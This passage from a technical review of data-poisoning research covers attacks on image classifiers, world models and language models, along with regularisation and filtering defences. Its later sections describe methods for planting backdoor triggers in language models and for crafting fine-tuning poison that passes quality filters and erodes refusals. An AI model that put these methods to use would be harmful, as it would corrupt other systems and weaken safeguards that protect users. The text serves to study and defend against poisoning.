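Lu and colleagues therefore used full datasets. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between 20 ordinary training steps for the learner's model on the clean and poisoned data and one step for the attacker along the total gradient. The attacker calculates the total gradient by implicit differentiation with conjugate gradients.

Most earlier attacks optimised their poisoned examples one at a time. TGDA instead trains a second neural network to turn clean images into poisoned ones in large batches, so the running time does not grow with the amount of poison. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. Lu and colleagues measure the damage by training a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

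The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, when the attacker could add 3% poison. Without poison, the three models were 92.35%, 98.04% and 99.13% accurate.

| Attack | How it models the learner's response | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Not at all | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
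| Min-max | Zero-sum shortcut | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Improved min-max | Zero-sum shortcut with a target model | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | Unrolled training steps | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA | Implicit differentiation with repeated retraining | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Against logistic regression, tackling the full bilevel problem, as TGDA does, gains the attacker little extra damage. The improved min-max attack does as much damage as TGDA by steering the learner towards a bad model chosen in advance, which avoids the full problem. Wrong labels alone do more than half as much damage as either attack. TGDA is faster than improved min-max, taking about an hour compared with 19 hours.

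Against the networks, TGDA was the only attack that lowered accuracy by more than half a point. On the convolutional network, the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, while TGDA took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points.

Measuring the damage in percentage points makes the networks look more robust than they were. The convolutional network's error rate rose by only 1.11 points, but that more than doubled it, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The error rate of logistic regression rose by 2.79 points, from 7.65% to 10.44%, which is an increase of only about a third.

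Min-max is a zero-sum shortcut that gives the attacker the opposite of the learner's objective, so the attacker tries to raise the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The poisoned examples then appear directly in the attacker's objective, which makes its gradient nonzero even with the model held fixed. But the attacker can raise this loss just by making the poisoned examples hard to fit, which need not affect predictions on clean data. In the example of the mean, a poisoned point at $z = 5$ adds 11.25 to the training loss, of which 10.125 comes from the poisoned point itself and only 1.125 from the clean points.

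When Lu and colleagues gave TGDA the zero-sum objective, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and made both networks slightly more accurate. The logistic regression result is surprising because min-max, with the same kind of objective, had lowered that model's accuracy by 2.55 points. The way the attacker solves the problem must therefore matter as well as the shortcut.

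The shortcut does work when no clean data are left. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-18, an image classifier that was 95% accurate on clean data. Its accuracy was still 93% with 20% of the data poisoned and 86% with 80% poisoned, but fell to 17% when all the data were poisoned, because the learner could no longer ignore the poisoned examples and learn from clean ones.

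Lu and colleagues describe gradient matching, which keeps the model at its clean parameters, but do not run it. The closest attack they test is a version of TGDA that never retrains the model between the attacker's steps. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.05 points and that of the fully connected network by 0.02. The drops are probably this small because the attacker's objective is flat at the clean model, as in the example of the mean.

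A single training step between the attacker's steps raised the losses to 2.38 points for logistic regression and 1.01 for the neural network, and 20 training steps raised them to 2.79 and 1.50. The attacker therefore got most of the benefit from a rough idea of the learner's response, though extra training steps helped more against the network than against logistic regression. Taking 20 attacker steps for each training step did the most damage, with losses of 3.06 and 1.71 points, but needed ten times as much computation as the standard attack. More computation did not always help, since 20 steps for both sides did less damage than the standard attack.

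When Lu and colleagues reversed the order of play, so that the defender led and the attacker followed, the losses fell from 2.79 to 2.56 points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.06 for the fully connected network and from 1.11 to 0.47 for the convolutional network. They conclude that a model is more robust if the defender moves first, even without any special defence. But their standard test trains a new model in the ordinary way on the finished poison. The losses may therefore be smaller because an attacker who follows prepares weaker poison, which would make them poorer evidence of what a defender could gain by training differently.

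TGDA did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on the digits. With 3% poison, a convolutional network that had been 69% accurate lost 4.3 percentage points, and ResNet-18 lost 5.5. MetaPoison, an attack that unrolls two training steps and averages over 24 networks, lowered their accuracy by about 1 and 2 points, though it was designed for targeted attacks. The TGDA attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight processors, even after Lu and colleagues had split the data into eight parts and attacked each separately.

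Larger budgets helped the attacker only modestly. Lu and colleagues tried budgets of up to 100%, which means one poisoned example for every clean one. At that budget, accuracy fell by far less than the share of poisoned examples. They had hoped it would fall by much more than that share, as it can with simpler learners.

### Surrogates

These attackers know what kind of model the learner will train. Without that knowledge, they would need a surrogate model. The next table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST when Lu and colleagues prepared the poison against one model and tested it on another, again with 3% poison.

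| Poison prepared against | Loss for logistic regression | Loss for fully connected network | Loss for convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

An attacker who used logistic regression as a surrogate would lose more than three quarters of the damage against either network. But poison prepared for the convolutional network worked on every model tested. It even harmed logistic regression more than poison prepared for logistic regression did, so the latter attack had not found the best poison. The losses in these experiments therefore depend on the particular searches used, and a better search could do more damage.

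Muñoz-González and colleagues had found a different pattern, in which poison transferred well between linear spam and malware detectors, and to some extent from these to a small neural network, but poorly from the network to the linear detectors. On digits, poison made for a convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random wrong labels, because the changes to the images were so small. The two studies used different attacks and training sets of very different sizes, and neither gives a rule for choosing a surrogate that would explain both sets of results.

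### Following the whole of training

TGDA relies on a formula that is exact only when the learner has reached an optimum, and a network has not reached one after 20 steps. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead differentiate through every training step. Plain reverse unrolling would need too much memory for a large network.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, applies checkpointing at several levels. It divides training into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To work backwards, it repeats the training in the last segment, dividing that segment into $k$ shorter ones. It continues dividing until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory, differentiates through those, deletes them and moves to the states before them. The repeated training must produce exactly the same states as the original, so REPLAY fixes the order of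 the data and every other random choice.

For $T$ training steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and does the work of about $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, plus the differentiation. With 10,000 steps and $k = 10$, it stores about 40 states and does the work of about five runs. Those 40 states are less than half of what single-level checkpointing would store for the network in the earlier comparison of methods. Unlike the back-gradient attack, REPLAY does not have to reconstruct earlier parameters approximately from later ones.

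An exact gradient can still be useless to an attacker. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training procedures, many of the gradients were infinite, and in general they did not help the search. A gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, but an attacker has to make larger ones. For example, the function $z + 0.01 \sin(1000z)$ rises by about 1 for each unit of $z$, but has tiny ripples on which the slope swings between −9 and 11. The slope at any one point is almost no help in predicting the function's value a little further on. The final loss of a network, as a function of its training data, can be similarly uneven.

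Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its outcome changes steadily as the training data change. To measure this, they train the model on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the second run to the third as from the first to the second, and give more weight to the parameters that move furthest. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean smoother training.

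They used the score to choose among variants of ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Wider networks and networks with scaled-down final outputs scored better. Scores also improved when batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, came before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest variants were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The attacker could also raise their validation loss much further by following the gradient.

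Engstrom and colleagues used 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and let the attacker alter 1,000 of them, or 2.5%. After each change to the poison, they trained a new model from a random initialization on reshuffled data, so the attacker could not tailor the poison to a single training run. Test accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data.

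The best earlier attack they knew of, Gradient Cancelling, lowered the same model's accuracy by less than one point. It first picks a bad set of parameters close to the clean ones, then looks for poison that makes the slope of the training loss zero there, so that training would stay at those parameters if it reached them. But a network's loss has zero slope at many sets of parameters, and training from scratch may end at a different one.

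Gradient Cancelling had a larger effect in its original paper, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own rule that every poisoned example must be a valid image, with pixel values in the normal range. They did not run TGDA, which had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.5 points with a slightly larger poisoning budget. Their attacker also had more freedom than TGDA's, because it replaced clean examples instead of adding to them and could change the labels, even to mixtures of several classes. These freedoms and the different network may each explain some of the difference between TGDA's 5.5 points and their 14, so that difference does not measure the value of accounting for the whole training process.

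The attacker had also prepared the poison against a learner altered to be smooth, a change that a defender would have no reason to make. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned data, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack kept about 70% of its effect. However, the smooth network is a very close surrogate for the standard one, so this result does not show how the poison would affect a learner with a different architecture or training data.

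### Attacks on a single prediction

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a deep network can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at classifying ordinary ones. This makes it hard to lower overall accuracy, but it suits a targeted attacker, who only needs the model to misclassify one particular input.

Gradient matching is also more promising for this purpose. The attacker's loss measures how far the model is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. Because the clean model usually classifies the target correctly, this loss is high and has a clear gradient, which can guide the attack even if the attacker keeps the model fixed.

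Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to target 100 images of planes from CIFAR-10. For each image, they tried to make the model give each of the nine wrong labels, poisoning 1% of the training data and training the model eight times per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but few of the 900 attacks had a rate close to that. About 59% succeeded in all eight runs, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

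Xu and colleagues wanted to predict which images would be hard to attack, so they trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. They then ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images in each class. For planes, the success rate was 47% on the most consistently classified images and 94% on the least.

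Part of that gap may come from images that the clean models already misclassified. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong answer, a clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues left these out of a later comparison because they would have counted as successful attacks.

A trained model's final confidence did not indicate which images were vulnerable. In a test where the attacker wanted planes classified as birds, images classified consistently during training had an average final confidence of 99.85%, and the attack succeeded 47% of the time. Images classified less consistently had a higher final confidence of 99.99%, but the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

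A large poisoning budget can hide differences in how hard targets are to attack. With 1% poison, attacks on images of dogs succeeded 96% of the time for the most consistently classified images and 99% for the least. With 0.1% poison, the rates were 26% and 66%. Adding more poison can still leave some attacks failing. In another test on ten hard targets, raising the poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

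The attack's success rate also depends on which wrong answer the attacker chooses. Among images of ships, it averaged 67% for the hardest wrong answer and 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues estimated this difficulty by measuring how large a single step from the clean model towards the wrong answer had to be before the prediction changed. In eight of the ten classes, the hardest wrong answer needed a larger step on average than the easiest.

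These measures are better at separating extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. For 200 randomly chosen images of one class, the correlation between consistency and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. With another attack, Bullseye Polytope, it was −0.51. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. There, gradient matching towards one wrong class succeeded 66% of the time for the most consistently classified images and 25% for the least. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models' behaviour during training was uninformative because they had not learned well enough from 500 images per class.

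All these attackers knew the learner's architecture and training procedure. Xu and colleagues chose this setting to measure the strongest threat, and note that targeted attacks become much less effective when the attacker has to use a surrogate.

### Poisoned world models

Some learners act on their predictions rather than only assigning labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Some agents plan using a learned world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who changes some of the recorded experience that a developer uses to update such a model.

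This attacker has the same kind of problem as the deceptive poacher. The altered records change the world model, which changes the agent's plans and therefore how much reward the agent collects in the real environment. The attacker wants that reward to be low, but also wants the poisoned model to stay close to the truth, because obviously wrong predictions would attract attention.

Hu and colleagues consider the full problem intractable and split it in two. In the first stage, the attacker looks for a world model that is nearly accurate but leads the agent to plan badly. To estimate how the agent would respond to each candidate, the attacker lets a simulated agent improve its plans for a number of steps, and avoids second derivatives with a value-function method. In the second stage, the attacker uses gradient matching to find altered records that would push the real model towards the chosen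 one.

The attack therefore models the agent's planning in some detail, but approximates how the altered records change the world model by using the direction of the training gradient at the starting parameters. That approximation is probably more reliable here than for a classifier trained from scratch, because the developer only fine-tunes a model that already works. Gradient Cancelling, which also picked a bad model first and then looked for suitable data, had little success against a network trained from a random start.

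In simulated control tasks, altering a small fraction of the records greatly reduced the agents' performance, and Hu and colleagues report that both stages were necessary. The altered records also evaded the detection methods the researchers tried, though none had been adapted to the attack. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the world model's architecture, its starting parameters and the loss used to update it. That assumption is realistic when a developer fine-tunes a publicly available model, but less so when the model is kept private.

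## Experiments in which the defender re-tunes or filters

The learners in those poisoning experiments kept the same training settings however much poison the data contained. A defender might instead change the settings after noticing that her model does badly on examples she trusts, or remove suspicious examples before training. An attack computed against a learner who does neither can seem more harmful than it would be against such a defender.

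Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the example of Xiao and co-workers, who reported in 2015 that an attacker could control which features a linear classifier relied on, even when the learner penalised large weights. But Xiao and co-workers kept the penalty constant at every level of poisoning.

### The second path in the total gradient

In the earlier example of a learner who estimates a mean from ten points, a poisoned point at $z = 5$ moves the estimate $w$ from 0 to 0.5. Suppose that she adds a penalty of $\frac12 h w^2$ to her training loss. The estimate becomes

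$$w = \frac{z}{10 + h},$$

so a penalty weight of $h = 10$ halves the shift to 0.25.

If she fixes $h$ at 10 in advance, an attacker who knows this can move $z$ to 10 and get 0.5 again. The penalty also does harm when nobody attacks. If all ten points were honest with a mean of 1, she would estimate 0.5.

The defender can do better by choosing $h$ after the data arrive. Suppose she has four trusted points with a mean of 0.25, and picks the $h$ that brings $w$ closest to that mean. She uses no penalty for $z$ between 0 and 2.5. Above 2.5 she sets $h = 4z - 10$, which keeps $w$ at 0.25 however far the attacker moves $z$. At $z = 5$, this gives the penalty weight of 10.

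An attacker who anticipates the re-tuning has a total gradient with two paths. If $A$ is the attacker's objective,

$$\frac{dA}{dz} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial w} \left( \frac{\partial w}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial w}{\partial h} \, \frac{dh}{dz} \right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect on the estimate with the penalty held fixed, and the second is the effect through the defender's choice of penalty. At $z = 5$ the first term is 0.05. The defender raises $h$ by 4 for each unit increase in $z$, and each unit increase in $h$ lowers $w$ by 0.0125, so the second term is −0.05 and the two cancel. An attacker who wants to maximise $w^2$ but ignores the second term would calculate a gradient of 0.025 and keep moving $z$ for no gain.

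The second path vanishes if the attacker maximises the same trusted loss that the defender minimises. At the defender's best penalty, a small change in the penalty has no first-order effect on that loss, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the penalty were fixed. The attacker must still update the penalty as the poison changes.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use this version in their experiments. In each round of the search, they train the model, work backwards through the training steps to compute both gradients, and then adjust the poisoned examples to increase the loss on the trusted data and the penalty to reduce it. They seek a saddle point, where neither the attacker nor the defender can gain by a small change. Because the problem is not convex, the search may end with a penalty slightly worse than the best one.

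### Fixed and re-tuned penalties compared

The 2023 experiments used pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training images, and the attacker could replace up to 35% of them. The defender had 500 trusted images for each of the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third, and the attacker knew all of these trusted images.

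For logistic regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four penalty settings, computing a separate attack for each: no penalty, a large constant one, the one that works best on clean data, and one re-tuned on the trusted images. With no penalty, or with the one chosen on clean data, the error rate rose sharply as the attacker added poison. With the large constant penalty it rose only moderately, but it was already higher before the attack, especially on CIFAR-10. The re-tuned penalty gave about the same error rate as no penalty when there was no poison, and about the same as the large penalty when there was a lot.

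They found the same pattern in neural networks with two hidden layers, where regularisation made a larger difference. They suggest that a network's flexibility gives the attacker more ways to change its decisions. Penalising the squares of the weights and penalising their absolute values gave similar protection.

*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, tested a network with about 266,000 parameters that learned to tell dogs from fish. With almost no penalty, the network's error rate reached 12% when 16.6% of the training data were poisoned. When the penalty was re-tuned, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the data were poisoned.

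The re-tuned penalty grew with the amount of poison. In the networks, which could have a different penalty for each layer, it grew faster in the later layers, which suggests that the attack affected those layers most. But separate penalties gave almost the same error rates as a single one. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) recommends that organisations using untrusted data re-tune regularly.

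The comparisons don't include a model trained on the trusted images alone. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments the defender had 171 trusted images and only 512 training images, so she might have done well by discarding the untrusted data. The 2023 experiments are more realistic in this respect, but 500 trusted images may still be enough to train a model to distinguish a 0 from an 8.

### When the trusted set is small or poisoned

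Re-tuning makes the defender a follower who reacts to the attacker's data, the same position that left the rangers open to deception. But re-tuning helps her here because she judges each setting on data the attacker cannot change.

The trusted data still have to be representative. In the example, the attacker could move the estimate to 0.25 only because the mean of the trusted points was 0.25 instead of 0. If individual points have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of four trusted points is typically off by about 0.5, and the mean of 100 by about 0.1. A smaller trusted set should therefore give less protection.

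In the 2023 experiments with logistic regression, this happened only on CIFAR-10. On the digits and the clothing, the re-tuned model had a lower error rate when the trusted set was smaller, probably because the attacker used the same trusted images to prepare the poison. With few images, the attacker finds poison that does more harm on those images than on new ones. When the learner used no penalty, a larger trusted set made the attack more effective on the digits and on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation.

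An attacker with its own large clean dataset would not have this difficulty, so a small trusted set would probably hurt only the defender. The experiments therefore do not support keeping the trusted set small. Re-tuning gave a lower error than using no penalty at every size tested, and the difference was largest for strong attacks.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test a poisoned trusted set, but the example shows what could go wrong. If the attacker adds a fifth trusted point at 5, the trusted mean rises from 0.25 to 1.2. With $z = 5$, the defender gets closest to the trusted mean by using no penalty, so the estimate returns to 0.5. The attacker can raise the estimate to 1.2 by moving $z$ to 12.

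Cross-validation on the collected data has the same weakness. It repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest, so if the data are poisoned, both parts will usually contain poison. The defender then favours settings that fit the poison.

### Re-tuning against backdoors

Trusted examples are less useful against a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. A model with a backdoor can do well on all of them, so the defender has no reason to change her settings.

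Stronger regularisation does not reliably help either. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) studies backdoor triggers made of a small patch of pixels. In tests with about 1% of the data poisoned, a stronger penalty tended to make the backdoor more effective. This is possible because a classifier's answer depends on the relative sizes of its weights, so a penalty that shrank them all in proportion would not change any answers. In the example of the mean, shrinking the estimate directly reduced the effect of the poison.

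*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) tests another kind of regularisation, which forced the attacker to use more poison. But strengthening the regularisation always made the model worse on ordinary test images. The backdoor also started to work at a lower level of poisoning than the defender needed to detect it.

Some defenders tune their settings by planting a backdoor themselves. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the defender uses her trusted data to poison her own model with a known trigger, tries different settings for her defence, and keeps those that leave the trigger least effective. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tunes a backdoor detector for language models on clean and deliberately poisoned copies of the inspected model. The clean copies let it limit false alarms too. Both methods choose the settings that work best against the defender's own attack, but a real attacker may use a different attack.

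### Damage and detectability in regression

A defender who filters her data gives the attacker another problem, because conspicuous points may never reach the training step. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study an attacker who maximises

$$\alpha L - (1 - \alpha) R,$$

where $L$ is the model's error on clean validation data and $R$ is the risk of detection. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about staying hidden. The risk is low for points that lie about as far from the clean model's predictions as ordinary noise would put them. The two quantities have different scales, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues normalise them to stop one from dominating the other.

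They tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, with between 253 and 9,868 training examples and up to 45% poison. They consider such levels realistic when the data come from many identical sensors, since an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. The table summarises how the defences performed with linear regression.

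| Defence | How it treats the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | Gives large errors less weight | Poor on all datasets except appliances |
| TRIM | Repeatedly retrains on the points with the smallest errors | Mostly good with little poison, worse with a lot |
| SEVER | Removes points with unusual training gradients | Similar to TRIM |
| Proda | Fits many models to small groups of points, refits each to the points it predicts best, and keeps the best model | Similar to TRIM |
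| DUTI | Uses trusted points to find the training points that do the most harm | Good except on house prices, where it had only eight trusted points |
| BayesClean (new) | Removes points far from the prediction, relative to the model's uncertainty | Better than most above 20–30% poison |

When the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped if less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, but did harm above that level. When the attacker cared mostly about staying hidden, most defences gave a larger error than no defence.

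Part of this may be due to how Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured and set up the defences. They report the change in error as a percentage of the error without a defence, and the stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model. If a filter adds 0.05 to the error, that is a 10% increase when the undefended error is 0.5 but 25% when it is 0.2. They also set the filters to reject 40% of the points at every level of poisoning. At 10% poison, even a filter that removed every poisoned point would discard a third of the clean data.

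Filters can also fail for a more basic reason. Most assume that poisoned points fit the model worse than clean ones, but the model was trained on the poisoned points too, so it may fit them well. Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, introduces the term "poisonability" while calculating how much poison makes the average error on poisoned points equal to that on clean points.

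The calculation is simple for a mean. Suppose that the clean points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fraction $p$ of the data is poison, all at $z$. The estimate is then $pz$. The average squared error is $1 + p^2 z^2$ for the clean points and $(1-p)^2 z^2$ for the poison, and these are equal when

$$p = \frac12 \left( 1 - \frac{1}{z^2} \right).$$

The clean and poisoned points have equal errors on average when the data is 48% poison at $z = 5$, but only 15% at $z = 1.2$. Above that level, the clean points have larger errors on average, so a filter based on errors may remove them and keep the poison. The attack has less effect at the smaller $z$, however. When the average errors are equal, the estimate is only 0.18 at $z = 1.2$, compared with 2.4 at $z = 5$.

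Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation for each prediction as well as a best guess. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases these standard deviations, which widens the range of points that the filter accepts. The defender needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the amount of poison. In a small artificial example, TRIM started to miss poisoned points at about 24% poison even though it was given their number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%.

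BayesClean is a strict filter, however. In the experiments it was set to keep only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. With clean data and normally distributed errors, that range would contain about 38% of the points. BayesClean was competitive in most of the tests on neural networks, but some defences left the networks performing worse than they did with no defence.

The attacker in these experiments prepared the poison against an undefended model, without knowing which defence the defender would use. An attacker who planned for BayesClean might do more damage, so these results could understate the harm.

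The undefended model was also weaker than it might have been, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set its regularisation penalty to zero. They did so because cross-validation on clean data had selected a very small penalty, although they had warned against choosing it that way in their 2023 study. A penalty re-tuned on trusted data might have reduced the damage from the stealthy attacks, but they did not test this.

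### What a robustness test has to specify

The same poisoned point can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the defender. Experimenters should therefore report which settings the defender can change, whether she chooses them before or after the poison arrives, and which data she uses to choose them. If she has trusted data, they should report how much there is and whether the attacker can see or alter it. If she uses a filter, they should report how many points it removes and how she chose that number.

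Experimenters also need to report which of these responses the attacker anticipated when preparing the poison. Otherwise, a small loss could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacker prepared for a different defender. They should report the error without any attack too, because a model with a very large fixed penalty may look robust only because it was inaccurate to begin with.

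Carnerero Cano treats filtering, choosing hyperparameters and training as stages of one pipeline. Testing them separately can mislead, because a filter changes the data the defender uses to tune her model, and an attacker who evades the filter may have to use poison that regularisation handles well. The 2023 study left the combination of regularisation and filtering for future work, and the 2026 experiments tested filters without regularisation. Their results therefore cannot be added together to estimate how well a defender who uses both would resist poisoning.

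## Experiments with language models

Engstrom and colleagues could differentiate through the whole training process because their image classifier was small enough to retrain after every change to the poison. Few attackers could do this with a large language model, which even its developer may train from scratch only once. Attackers therefore approximate the training process very roughly or ignore it, and experiments give some idea of how much this weakens their attacks.

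Attackers can poison a language model's training data in either pre-training or fine-tuning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, some of which teach it to refuse harmful requests.

### Poison prepared on a fixed model

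In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poison pre-training data defensively, so that the owner of a dataset can find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and tries to make any model trained on the data answer the prompt with the response. The secret sequence never appears in the data.

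The method is gradient matching on a clean model with parameters $\theta$. If $s$ is the secret and $\ell$ is the training loss, the owner searches for texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that solve

$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_n} \; \cos\Big( \nabla_\theta \ell(s), \; \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i) \Big).$$

Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the search adjusts the probability of each token at each position and then samples texts from those probabilities.

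Bouaziz and colleagues then trained new models from scratch, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In the main tests, they poisoned about 0.003% of the tokens. They counted how many tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. Each token had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being there by luck. For the largest model, the probability of getting its results by chance was about $10^{-55}$. This probability shows how confident the owner can be that the model saw the data, not how reliably the model writes out the secret. With five-token responses, 20% of the tokens were in the top 20 for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest.

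The fixed-model approximation therefore worked, as it often does in targeted attacks on image classifiers, even though the new models started from different parameters and trained on billions of other tokens. The owner also did not need to know the size of the other party's model. Poison prepared on the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison prepared on a model of its own size.

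With the 360-million-parameter model, the optimised texts gave a chance probability of $10^{-14}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ at best for texts made by pairing tokens from the prompt and response by hand. Inserting the secret itself worked better than both, so optimisation helped only because the owner had ruled that method out, since a developer could stop the model from repeating its training text word for word. The optimised texts also read as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier flagged every one of them.

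Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, study an attacker who plans for such a filter. The developer scores fine-tuning examples for quality and keeps only the best. The attacker wants examples that survive this selection and also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The objective for an example $x$ is

$$\max_x \; P(x) - \lambda \big[ \max(0, \, \tau - Q(x)) \big]^2,$$

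where $P(x)$ is the cosine between the example's training gradient and the average gradient of openly harmful examples, and $Q(x)$ is a quality score. The penalty applies only if the quality falls below the threshold $\tau$. A language model rewrites each example many times, and the attacker keeps the best versions.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 1,900 clean ones. Another language model rated their answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for Llama3-8B, which scored 1.28 before fine-tuning.

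| Fine-tuning data | No filtering | Lowest-scoring 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 2.74 | 1.73 |
| With openly harmful examples | 4.64 | 1.69 |
| With optimised examples | 3.94 | 4.01 |

Openly harmful examples did more damage when the developer kept everything, but the strictest filter removed all of them and left 91 of the 100 optimised examples. Only about 200 examples remained in total, so the filter raised the share of poison from 5% to about 45%. The other two models scored 3.30 and 3.43 after the same filtering, compared with about 1.7 for clean data. Li and colleagues obtained these results by rewriting harmful examples. Poison made from harmless examples had much less effect, and on one model it had none.

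The attacker in this study models the filter carefully but barely models the training. It is unclear how much even the single gradient contributes. Removing the first stage of the search, which maximises $P(x)$ alone, lowered the score of Llama2-7B from 3.30 to 2.64, but Li and colleagues did not test a version without the gradient, such as examples rewritten for quality alone.

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They used a model's gradients to optimise a backdoor trigger and compared it with an arbitrary fixed trigger. Each attack poisoned 40 examples, about 1% of the fine-tuning data. On a task of classifying film reviews, the fixed trigger had no effect on two Flan-T5 models, while the optimised trigger lowered their accuracy by 48% and 55%. On two LLaMA2 models, the triggers worked similarly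 well. The fixed trigger lowered accuracy by 47% on the smaller model and 40% on the larger, compared with 41% and 47% for the optimised trigger.

### Attacks that optimise nothing

The largest poisoning experiments on pre-training did not use gradients to design the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poison a backdoor requires. They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models received far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the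 phrase appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

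A simple calculation suggests why clean text might not dilute such a backdoor. Let $v$ be the strength of the planted behaviour after the trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for full strength. Suppose that $n_p$ poisoned documents pull $v$ towards 1, while regularisation pulls it towards 0 as strongly as $c$ documents would. The model minimises

$$n_p (v - 1)^2 + c v^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{n_p}{n_p + c}.$$

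The number of clean documents does not appear, because none of them contains the trigger. In the earlier mean-estimation example, by contrast, every clean point pulled the estimate back.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. In another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If so, an attacker could benefit from modelling the training process. However, outsiders rarely control the order of the data, and at realistic poisoning rates few steps would contain more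 than one poisoned document.

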